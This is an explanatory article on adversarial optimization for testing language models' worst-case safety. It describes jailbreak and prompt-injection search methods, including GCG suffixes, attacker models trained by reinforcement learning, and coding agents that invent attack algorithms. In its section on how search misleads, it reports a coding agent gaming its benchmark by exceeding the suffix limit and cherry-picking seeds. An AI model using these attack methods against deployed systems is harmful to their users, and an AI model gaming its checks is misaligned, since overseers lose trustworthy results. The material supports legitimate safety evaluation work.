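# Adversarial optimization as a test of worst-case model safety

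## What it means to test a model's worst case

Adversarial optimization tests an AI system by searching for the inputs that make it behave worst. A search algorithm, or a second model trained as an attacker, proposes an input, scores the system's response for harm, and uses the score to decide what to try next. AI developers and government testers run these searches on language models before and after release. They also use older methods, such as fixed lists of harmful questions and teams of people who write attacks by hand.

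Worst-case safety is how a model behaves on the input an opponent would pick, while average-case safety is how it behaves on a typical draw from some collection of inputs. A model that refuses 99.9% of the harmful requests on a test has been measured only on the average case, and an attacker's chance of success can't be inferred from that rate. If every attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, someone who made about 700 attempts, which a script can do quickly, would have even odds of at least one success. A real attacker might do better by studying each refusal and rewording the next request, or worse if the model refuses that particular request every time.

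A model's resistance to known attacks can be a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could make it do. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 (a system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model) describes an outside partner's test of the model's defences against misuse for hacking. The model complied with none of the harmful single-message requests, even when the partner added 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent about two additional days extending their own attack to longer sessions in which the model operates tools. They sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of malicious activity, though not reliably a whole task. These were interim results from a short testing window.

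### A formal definition

Write $X$ for the set of inputs a test allows, and $h(x)$ for the harm score, between 0 and 1, of the system's response to input $x$. Average-case and worst-case harm are then

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[h(x)], \qquad W = \sup_{x \in X} h(x).$$

Here $D$ is a distribution over inputs, such as a sample of ordinary traffic or the prompts in a benchmark. The supremum is the smallest number that no $h(x)$ exceeds; when $X$ is finite, it is the maximum. Changing the mix of traffic changes $A$ but not $W$, which depends only on the system, the scoring and the set $X$.

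Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful reply on another. $h(x)$ therefore has to be an average over runs, such as the probability of a harmful reply. Scoring the worst possible reply would make the definition useless, because a model that samples from its full range of outputs gives some probability to every string of text, including the harmful ones. One harmful reply in fifty runs is evidence that $h(x)$ is somewhere around 2%, which is a much weaker finding than "this prompt breaks the model".

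No tester can compute $W$ by trying everything. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), there are $10^{500}$ different prompts of just 100 tokens. What a tester has is a list of inputs tried, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the most harmful response among them. Since every $x_i$ belongs to $X$,

$$\max_{i \le n} h(x_i) \le W.$$

The harm caused by any attack found is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, $W$. More searching can raise this bound or leave it unchanged, but testers can't tell from the attacks they have found how far it is below $W$. An upper bound would require an argument covering every input in $X$, including the ones nobody tried. This uncertainty also makes models hard to compare. If testers find severe harm in one model and mild harm in another, the second may be safer, or the search may have been poorly suited to it.

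Testing methods differ in how they choose the $x_i$. A static benchmark fixes them in advance and gives every model the same prompts. In human red-teaming, people choose them, often with tools, guided by experience and by what the model has just done. In automated attack search, an algorithm or model uses the harm scores to choose them.

Some automated searches optimize for something other than $W$. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define the task as finding a set of prompts that maximizes the weighted sum of harm scores across six categories of failure. Their search limits the number of prompts and requires a minimum level of difference among them, as well as a minimum share of categories in which at least one prompt crosses a threshold. A search could do well on this objective by finding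 a broad range of failures without coming near the single worst input, so a reader needs to know which of the two objectives a red-teaming search used.

### Existence, frequency and effort

People who ask about a model's worst case may be asking about existence, frequency or effort. Existence is whether any input in $X$ produces harm above some threshold. Frequency is the share of inputs from a stated distribution that do so. Effort is the smallest budget of queries, computation, money or expert time that gives an attacker a chosen chance of success, such as 50%.

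OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more than one kind of figure for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. One is a frequency per query: the model resisted 99.79% of injection attempts by OpenAI's own automated attacker. Another takes account of the attacker's effort, though only by allowing repeated attempts. On a different set of 1,810 attacks curated by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Repetition alone does not explain the difference between the two results. Fifteen independent tries at a 0.21% failure rate would succeed at least once about 3% of the time, so the Gray Swan attacks must also have been stronger per attempt than those from OpenAI's attacker.

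For jailbreaks, OpenAI plots a "worst-case defender success rate" against the number of attempts an attacker gets. With $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The name slightly overstates what is measured, since the attempts come from particular attackers and the true worst-case rate could be lower. But the curve suits the problem, because to interpret it readers must consider how many attempts an attacker can make.

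The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. Asking whether a vulnerability exists therefore can't help anyone choose between two of these models or decide whether a new safeguard was worth building. The frequency of failures on the distribution $D$ is a poor guide against an opponent, who can ignore $D$ and send only the inputs that work. The effort needed to find a failure still differs between systems, so it matters most once nearly every system is breakable. Developers have begun to state their aims in terms of this effort. OpenAI, for example, considers it likely that some reusable jailbreaks exist for any deep-learning model, and tries to make them take considerable time to find.

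Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the effort required, just as it gives a lower bound on the worst-case harm. An attack that took a team six hours shows that six hours can be enough, but a better method might have needed only one. The upper bound falls as attackers improve.

The other two questions, whether a failure exists and how often it occurs in ordinary use, are still useful. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, the next attacker can reuse it with almost no effort, so the existence of even one can matter a great deal if a single success is enough to cause disaster. When there is no attacker, as when an agent deletes a user's files by mistake, frequency in ordinary use is the natural measure.

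### Who attacks, with what access, against which safeguards

$W$ is undefined until $X$ and $h$ are fixed. A threat model fixes them by stating who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and what resources they have. Changing the goal alone can change the result enormously. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reported that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow class of biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting a subset of topics.

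Attackers can have different levels of access to a model. An attacker with query access can send inputs and read replies, like any customer. Some providers also return output probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to each possible next token. With these, the attacker can see when a change of wording makes compliance slightly more likely, even if the reply is still a refusal, and a search can build on that change. An attacker who has the full weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can calculate how each change to the input would affect the output, and can also alter the model by training it further or removing parts of it.

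Testers sometimes have more access than any customer. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and live labels from its classifiers. In every round up to launch, AISI found jailbreaks that worked across the cyber domain, often within hours. Outsiders would presumably have needed longer to find them, but anyone who can send a prompt could use them. The jailbreaks are therefore relevant to public use, but the time AISI took to find them doesn't show how long the public would need. Testers can also have too little access. Anthropic's public bug bounty drew roughly 100,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak, but participants had no programming interface for automated attacks and could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists both limits as reasons for caution.

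The worst case also depends on which safeguards stand between the attacker and harmful help. GPT-5.6 Sol has several layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers monitor its internal activity and can pause a reply midway. A fast filter then sends conversations on sensitive topics to a slower reasoning model, which can block the response. OpenAI may also suspend accounts with a pattern of misuse. It runs its standard jailbreak test on the model without the full production stack and tests the protected system separately. The bare model and the whole system have different worst cases, so a result for one should not be taken as a result for the other.

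A universal jailbreak works across most or all harmful requests in a domain without a redesign for each. OpenAI focuses on these for cyber misuse because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new trick for every exchange must spend effort each time and gets worse work out of the model. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants text in, say, a web page or an email, and the user is the victim. This attacker usually controls only part of what the model reads. In OpenAI's tests, that part is a single message, which makes $X$ smaller than in a jailbreak test.

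### The lesson from image classifiers

Much of the caution about weak attacks comes from a decade of work on image recognition. In the standard problem there, $X$ contained every version of a photograph in which each pixel had changed by at most 8/255 of its range, too little to matter to a person. The attacker won if the classifier gave the wrong label. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues noted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that such changes can often reduce a classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing, even when its average accuracy on ordinary images is better than a person's.

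Many proposed defences looked strong in their inventors' tests. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that a number of them had only disabled the attack used against them. The usual attack follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the classifier's error. A defence that adds a processing step with no usable gradient blocks this attack, but the damaging images still exist. Athalye and colleagues found those images by replacing the step with a smooth approximation. An attack tailored to a particular defence in this way is called an adaptive attack. By 2020 many researchers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences, yet Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke a further batch by tailoring a stronger attack to each. In the notation above, these defences had lowered the highest $h(x_i)$ that their inventors could find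 but had hardly changed $W$.

### Why language models are harder

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the move to language models has made each part of this problem worse. It starts from the fact that even the small, well-defined pixel problem remains largely unsolved.

Defining the problem is harder because neither $h$ nor $X$ has a natural form. "Harmful" has no formal definition, whereas whether a label is wrong is a matter of fact. Attacks on image classifiers limited pixel changes to keep the picture looking the same, since replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog changes the correct label without fooling the classifier. Jailbreaks need no such limit because a harmful reply is unwanted whatever the input was. Researchers therefore let attackers send any input, and often let them retrain the model as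 well. But allowing any input also allows trivial cases. For example, a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful passage already in the prompt produces harmful text without revealing a new weakness.

Searching for the worst input is also harder with text than with images. Pixel values vary smoothly, so an attacker can follow the gradient all the way to the input. Text comes in separate tokens, and harm has no gradient, so attackers optimize a proxy instead, such as the probability that the reply begins with "Sure". Rando and colleagues judge the resulting search to be close to random, and add that people are still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. Of their arguments, this last one has held up least well. It rests on a 2024 study, and Wei and colleagues have since reported the opposite on one mid-sized open model under equal query budgets.

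Rando and colleagues' complaint about defences holds up better. For small pixel changes, researchers could sometimes prove that no input in $X$ would succeed, which gave them the upper bound that testing can't provide. Rando and colleagues see little hope of an equivalent proof for language models, because there is no formal objective and no limit on attacks.

Testers commonly use another language model to judge whether a reply was harmful, but that model makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. Companies also update their models without notice, so one team may be unable to repeat another's result on the same system.

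An earlier workshop version, Rando, Zhang and colleagues' *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), records several objections. Some researchers reply that the problems look messier because the field is finally working on the real ones. Others think jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid a behaviour on every input, whereas a classifier must still assign every label correctly. That seems right about the goal, but the search is so hard because "every input" means an unbounded $X$. A third group holds that layered defences offering probabilistic protection may be good enough. Anyone who takes that view has given up on driving $W$ to zero, and has to show what resources an attacker needs to get through.

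## How automated attack search works

Every automated attack search repeats a loop of proposing an input, scoring the target's response, and using the score to choose the next input. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and even human red-teaming as versions of this loop.

The search depends heavily on how attempts are scored. An attacker wants a score fine enough to improve before the attack succeeds. Nasr and colleagues point out that scoring only success or failure essentially turns the search into random guessing. Against a well-defended model, nearly every attempt fails, and a near miss gets the same score as a hopeless attempt. The attacker's access determines which scores are available, which accounts for many of the differences between families of attack.

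| Family | What the search optimizes | Access | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Probability that the reply opens with a chosen phrase | Full weights | Gibberish text, heavy tuning, getting stuck |
| Random search | Probability of a chosen first token | Output probabilities | Results that depend on the starting point |
| Attacker language model | A judge's harm score | Text replies | Stalling on hard targets |
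| General prompt optimizer | A judge's average score over many requests | Text replies and control of the system prompt | Inheriting the judge's mistakes |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Reward for successful attacks across many scenarios | Very many queries, often with extra feedback | Collapse onto a few tactics |
| Coding agent that writes attack algorithms | Loss reached within a fixed amount of computation | Full weights, in the published work | Gaming the benchmark |

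### Gradient search and random search

The best-known gradient method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), dates from 2023 and now serves mainly as a baseline for newer attacks. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left a harmful request as it was and added a suffix, a short run of extra tokens, after it. GCG looks for the suffix that minimizes

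$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^\star \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y^\star_i \mid x, y^\star_{<i}).$$

Here $x$ is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and $y^\star$ is a target opening of $H$ tokens in which the model agrees to help and restates the request. The loss is zero when the model is certain to begin its reply this way, and it grows as that opening becomes less likely. The method relies on the fact that models tend to continue complying once they have begun. Restating the request matters because, if the target were only a word of agreement, the search could produce a suffix that gets it by changing the subject to something harmless.

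Minimizing this loss is awkward because text comes in discrete tokens. GCG represents the token at position $i$ as a vector $e_a$ with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a single one. The loss is a smooth function of that vector, so its gradient gives an estimate of what would happen if token $v$ replaced token $a$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{i \to v}) - \mathcal{L}(x) \approx \nabla_{e_a}\mathcal{L}(x) \cdot (e_v - e_a).$$

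The estimate is good for tiny movements away from $e_a$. But no valid text lies between token vectors, so replacing a token means moving the whole distance from one vector to another. Over that distance, an estimate based on the slope at $e_a$ can be badly wrong.

GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. For each position in the suffix, it lists the tokens with the most promising estimates, draws a random batch of replacements from these lists, and runs the model on each one to get its true loss. It keeps the best replacement and repeats the process with the updated suffix. Nasr and colleagues give a typical run for a 20-token suffix as 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total.

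Small details of such a search can greatly change the result. An older method, AutoPrompt, used the same kind of gradient as GCG, but at each step it chose one position in advance and tried replacements only there. When Zou and colleagues tried both methods on getting the open model Vicuna to output exact harmful strings, AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings and GCG on 88%. A tester who had only AutoPrompt would have greatly overestimated Vicuna's robustness.

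GCG needs the target's weights, but an attacker can run it on open models and try the results on closed ones. Zou and colleagues optimized each suffix over several requests and several open models at once. These suffixes worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude. The method did poorly against slightly later models. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists its success rate as 12.5% on GPT-4o and 3% on Claude 3.5, on a different set of requests.

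Random search can find attacks using only the model's output probabilities, which avoids the heavy computation of gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, combined a hand-written prompt template with a 25-token suffix. At each step, their algorithm changed a few neighbouring tokens at a random position in the suffix and kept the change if it raised the log-probability that the reply would begin with a chosen word of agreement. It ran for up to 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts.

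The attacks reached a 100% success rate on 50 harmful requests for every leading model the team tried, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Random search did not produce all of these results. Claude models did not return output probabilities, so the team attacked them in other ways. The figure is also dated, since the newest of these models came out in 2024. The more lasting finding is that a crude search can be enough when it has an informative score and a good starting point.

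### Language models as attackers

Gradient or random search tends to find suffixes that no person would write. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead used one language model to write well-formed test questions for another, because these represent failures that ordinary users might run into. In later systems, the attacker model sees the target's reply and rewrites its prompt accordingly.

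Nasr and colleagues built an evolutionary version that needs no gradients or probabilities. It keeps a pool of past attempts. At each step, it prompts an attacker model to improve on some of them, given their scores and descriptions of how the target reacted. A second model scores the target's reaction from 1 to 10, which gives the search more information than a yes or no would. The pool is sorted into cells by length and diversity, and each cell keeps only its best entry, so a long and unusual attack can stay in the pool even when a short, familiar one scores higher. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler evolutionary algorithm and doubt that the choice between the two matters much.

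An attack search can work without feedback. The basic form of Jailbreak-Zero, developed at Meta, has an attacker model write between 1,000 and 10,000 proposals in one go, given only a description of the policy it should break. It tests each proposal on a small open model that stands in for the real target, samples five replies, and keeps the proposal only if all five are harmful, which favours attacks that work reliably over ones that succeed once by chance. Hu and colleagues found that this produced more successful attacks, and a wider variety of them, than iterative methods did with the same amount of computation. Most of the attacks also worked on the intended target.

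OpenAI researchers found the reverse on a GPT-5-series model. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave a fixed attacker model the same number of queries either as independent tries or as a sequence in which it could learn from each reply. The sequence succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. The results probably differ because the targets differed in difficulty. Thousands of independent guesses will find plenty of attacks if a fair share of first guesses work, but learning from failed attempts is more useful when first guesses almost never work.

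An attacker doesn't even need software made for attacking. Developers use prompt optimizers, programs that rewrite a model's instructions to raise its score on some useful task. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, took three of them, MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA, and replaced the useful task with harm. Given a set of harmful requests $x$, a target model $M$ and a judge $J$ that rates danger from 0 to 1, the optimizers searched for the system prompt

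$$s^\star = \arg\max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,J(x, M(s,x))\,].$$

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Someone building an application can usually set it, but an ordinary chat user can't, so the results apply to attackers who build applications.

SIMBA, the strongest of the three, raised the mean danger score of the small open model Qwen 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.79 in at most four optimization steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0.05 to 0.35. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 0.65 to 0.77, but it had reached 0.65 with just a plain instruction to always answer. The objective is an average over requests, so the search favors prompts that work broadly. The worst single reply must have scored at least as high as the mean. GPT-5.1 assigned these scores and also served as the judge during optimization, and Shamsi and colleagues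 checked only 25 of its ratings by hand. Qwen's rise is too large for small rating errors to explain, but the smaller changes deserve more caution.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The attacker models described so far can learn during a search, but most don't retain what they learned for the next one. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker's weights to make high-reward attacks more likely, so the attacker can use what it learned on new targets. But once the attacker finds one trick that works, this training does little to make it look for others.

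Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured this problem at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 to attack GPT-4 Turbo. When the only substantial reward was a moderation filter's rating of the reply, 96% of attacks succeeded, but they were nearly identical, with a diversity score of 0.02. An untrained attacker scored 0.24 for diversity but succeeded 1% of the time.

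Their remedy had two parts. A language model first wrote a large and varied list of goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal in turn, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}.$$

The example term keeps an attack close to a sample attack for its goal, and the diversity term rewards a difference in style from the attacker's earlier attempts. The length term was necessary because attackers could look original by padding their prompts with arbitrary text. The reward multiplies the terms, so an attacker can't make up for neglecting one by doing very well on another. With this reward, attacks succeeded 79% of the time and their diversity rose to 0.14, still well below the untrained attacker's.

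*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes an attacker trained against the agent in OpenAI's Atlas web browser. The attacker could first test a draft attack in a simulator, which ran the agent on the draft and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Outside attackers don't see this record. It gave the attacker detailed feedback on tasks where success might depend on dozens of steps by the agent. In one attack, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

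GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, expanded this into self-play, where the attacker and its opponents train at the same time. Its training started from GPT-5.5's weights and used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models. In each round, as Wallace and colleagues describe it, the training system picks a defender model and an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code. It gives GPT-Red a harmful goal and one place to write, such as a single search result. GPT-Red can try drafts on the defender, often with access to the defender's token probabilities, before submitting a final attack.

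Programs and language models check whether this attack stays within the threat model. GPT-Red gets a reward of zero for an invalid attack, such as one that alters something a real attacker couldn't reach. If the attack is valid, the system inserts it and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender pursues the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the user's original task.

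If the defender didn't have to finish the task, it could score perfectly by refusing everything or by giving up whenever a document looked suspicious. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) notes that the same problem affects evaluation, since a model that does less is harder to attack but hasn't become robust in a useful way. Refusing everything would also stop the attacker from learning, because no attack would earn a reward.

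In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate repeatedly climbed and then dropped as the defender learned to resist the current tactic. Early in training, the attacker used blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions. It later used more elaborate attacks, including text that imitated the defender's reasoning so that the defender treated it as a conclusion it had already reached. Later versions of the attacker were better against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker was not simply forgetting one trick as it learned the next. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others.

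In preliminary runs of two-player training with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tactics. Wallace and colleagues then trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, so that it had to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. When they took attacks found on one of nine defenders and replayed them against the other eight, many failed.

Once trained, GPT-Red could also refine its attacks on a simulation of its target. It did this with an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used the attacks on the live agent. It got an expensive item repriced at $0.50 and another customer's order cancelled. In a replicated prompt-injection contest, it succeeded in many more scenarios than human red-teamers had. GPT-Red is less effective in some areas because it had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns,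 and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, so a low success rate there would be weaker evidence of safety.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

People designed the search procedures for all of these attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers from Tübingen, London and the MATS research programme gave that job to coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6. The agent started with the code and results of 33 published attacks, most of them descendants of GCG. It wrote a new algorithm, ran it under a fixed limit on arithmetic operations, read the resulting loss, and tried again, for about a hundred rounds.

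The targets in the main run were meaningless strings of random tokens, so an algorithm should only be able to force the model to produce one by optimizing well. The researchers then tested the algorithms on a problem the agent had not worked on, prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist it. The agent's best algorithm succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. In a separate run aimed at GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for harm, the agent's best algorithm succeeded on 80% of held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best published attack.

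Most of the improvement came from combining existing methods. For example, the agent would merge one method's way of smoothing gradients with another's way of ranking candidate tokens, then try many settings of the result. Its few new ideas were ways to get unstuck. One algorithm counted the steps since its last improvement and replaced some tokens at random when the count got too high. A refined version first returned to the best state found so far. In the safeguard run, the agent added iterated local search, a known technique from other optimization problems. It settles on a solution, changes a few tokens, improves the result again, and keeps the new version if it is better.

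The library of human work helped the agent a great deal. Its best loss on one model was 0.12 when it had all 33 methods and 2.12 when it began with GCG alone, even though it had internet access in both cases. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, partly because the agent had to run each attack to the end before it could learn from it. That seems fair, and newer models than Opus 4.6 are now available. So far, though, the evidence shows only that agents are very good at improving a known kind of attack. All of these algorithms also need the target's weights, so they can't run directly against a model that returns only text.

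### How search misleads

A search can stop at a local optimum, an input that no small change improves even though a very different input would do better. This happened in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B. Their template alone never worked on this model, and adding random search raised the success rate to 50%. When they started the search on hard requests from suffixes that had worked on easier ones, the rate rose to 100%. The model was the same throughout, and it had seemed safe on half of the requests because the earlier search began from a poor starting point.

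An attack search can succeed even after its scores have stayed flat for a while. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against a defence called Data Sentinel, the attacker's scores stayed low at first. Midway through training, the attacker found a few attacks that partly worked and rapidly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence. A tester whose budget ran out before then would have reported that the defence was strong.

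Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this kind of stall. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the attacker write several attacks on the same goal and compares each one's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \eta}.$$

The quantity $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages attack $i$; $\sigma_r$ is the spread of rewards in the group, and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attack in the group fails, every $A_i$ is zero and the group provides no training signal. With a success-or-failure reward, a target that defeats all of the attacker's early attempts can therefore appear unbreakable when training never got started. Random restarts, disturbances and large pools of candidates help a search get unstuck, but they cannot show that the best attack found is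 the best possible.

When a search finds few successful attacks, running a different search may be the only way to find out whether the first was too weak. On a version of Llama 3 8B that researchers had hardened against jailbreaks, Hu and colleagues list a success rate of 2% for GCG and 83% for their own method. Even agreement between searches is weak evidence that no stronger attack exists. In the *Claudini* experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and another agent, Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same algorithmic idea, which the researchers suspect may be a local optimum among algorithms.

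Lack of diversity is harder to notice, because the success rate can keep rising while the range of attacks shrinks. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, applied GRPO to training attackers and defenders together, and reported that attacks became less varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce the effect with a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender. Tava measured the average distance $d_b$ between attacks written for the same harmful behaviour $b$, and divided the total after $u$ updates by the total for the untrained attacker:

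$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

After 24 updates this ratio was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, so the attackers had lost more than a third of their diversity. Meanwhile, their first-attempt success against the original defender rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points. In two runs diversity first rose well above its starting level, so a check after four rounds would have missed the problem. The experiment was small, evaluated only 26 behaviours and did not compare different rewards, but the results were close across the three runs.

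If a tester only wants to show that severe harm is possible, one good attack is enough. Variety matters when developers use the results to fix the model. They may train the model to resist the tactic the attacker uses most, run the same attacker again, and see its success rate drop sharply, even though tactics it had stopped exploring still work. Measuring variety is also unreliable. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from one rival method seemed quite diverse by their metric but fairly uniform to a human reader.

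Search can also exploit flaws in the score. Nasr and colleagues observed an attacker that was supposed to make a model output a chosen phrase. It learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score because language models tend to continue repetitions, but this revealed little about the defence. Some of OpenAI's attackers found rules that the automatic grader applied too literally. In one case, the defender was told not to use Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. Any reply in Chinese characters would fail the check, though few people would call that a security failure.

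The 96% success rate in Beutel and colleagues' experiment has a similar weakness. The attacks produced replies that the moderation filter rated as unsafe, but when the researchers checked whether the replies met each attack's specific goal, plain reinforcement learning scored zero. Their improved multi-step attackers scored only 3%, because they too had mostly optimized for the filter's rating rather than the harder part of the reward.

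Coding agents have more ways to cheat. After about 95 versions in one *Claudini* run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to lengthen the suffix beyond the permitted limit, search for favorable random seeds and start each run from the previous best answer. Its training loss fell sharply, but results on held-out targets did not improve as much. In the same role, GPT-5.5 started the search with the whole random target copied into the input, which had room for it. This was within the rules and gave a very low loss, but the resulting algorithm did worse than ordinary tuned methods on the prompt-injection test.

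A judge's errors matter more in a search than in a fixed test because the search selects for them. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its mistakes are independent. A benchmark of 300 prompts against a perfectly safe model would then show a failure rate of about 1%, close to the true rate of zero. A search that tries 300 prompts against the same model and keeps the highest-scoring result would have about a 95% chance of producing a false success. The highest harm found is a lower bound on the worst case only if the judge scored that reply correctly.

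Researchers can remove some false successes by testing attacks on targets that were not used in the search, which is how the *Claudini* team caught the inflated scores. OpenAI's training system for GPT-Red rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for something like a translation. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. That is practical for a few hundred attacks but not for the 110,592 that Tava's three attackers generated during training, so long training runs still depend on automatic scores.

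## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

An attack success rate can be calculated per attempt, prompt, goal or attacker, and the choice can change the figure greatly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its model tests, includes a red-teaming contest from November 2026 in which participants sent 5.7 million messages. Only 2.8% of the messages broke a model, but 26% of the participants (1,179 of 4,508) broke one at least once.

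### Four success rates

Suppose a test has $G$ goals, each a harmful request, and the attacker makes $n$ attempts at each. Let $z_{g,j}$ equal 1 if attempt $j$ at goal $g$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The per-attempt rate is the plain average:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{1}{Gn}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{g,j}.$$

It estimates the average of $p_g$, the probability that a single attempt at goal $g$ works.

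A per-prompt rate measures how many of the attacker's $M$ prompts work reliably enough to reuse. The tester runs each prompt $x_i$ several times, records the share of runs that succeed, $\hat h(x_i)$, and counts the prompts that reach some threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat h(x_i)\ge\theta\big].$$

Whether an attack counts as successful can depend heavily on how many harmful replies the test requires. Hu and colleagues required five out of five, and a prompt that produces a harmful reply 80% of the time passes that test only about a third of the time. If one in five were enough, the same prompt would almost always pass.

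The per-goal rate within $k$ attempts counts a goal as broken if any of the $k$ attempts succeeds:

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_{j\le k} z_{g,j}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{ASR@}k] = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big[1-(1-p_g)^k\big].$$

The formula on the right assumes that attempts are independent.

Universal coverage is the share of goals that one reusable attack $\tau$, such as a fixed prefix, can break. With $z_g(\tau)$ equal to 1 if $\tau$ works on goal $g$,

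$$U(\tau) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} z_g(\tau).$$

Coverage can be far below the per-goal rate. If an attacker has 25 attacks and each breaks a different one of 25 goals, the attacker can break every goal, but the best single attack covers only 4% of them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, reports something close to $U$ for Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an automated search for prefixes that get requests past a safety classifier. On 25 harmful biology requests, BPJ evaded Anthropic's classifier 92–100% of the time, depending on the model. Any exchange the classifier did not block counted as an evasion, even if the reply was harmless.

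### How equal averages can hide different risks

Suppose every goal breaks with probability 1% per attempt. With 100 independent attempts on each goal, the attacker breaks $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of the goals. Now suppose that half the goals break with probability 2% per attempt and the other half never break. The average per attempt is still 1%, but the attacker breaks only $\tfrac12(1-0.98^{100})$, or 43%, of the goals. After 1,000 attempts on each goal, the attacker has broken practically every goal in the first case but can't have broken more than half in the second.

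For a given average $p$, ASR@$k$ is highest when all goals are equally vulnerable, because $1-(1-p)^k$ rises steeply at first and then flattens as $p$ grows. If two goals start with the same $p$, making one easier to break adds less to ASR@$k$ than making the other harder by the same amount takes away. If a tester publishes only the average, readers cannot work out what a persistent attacker would achieve.

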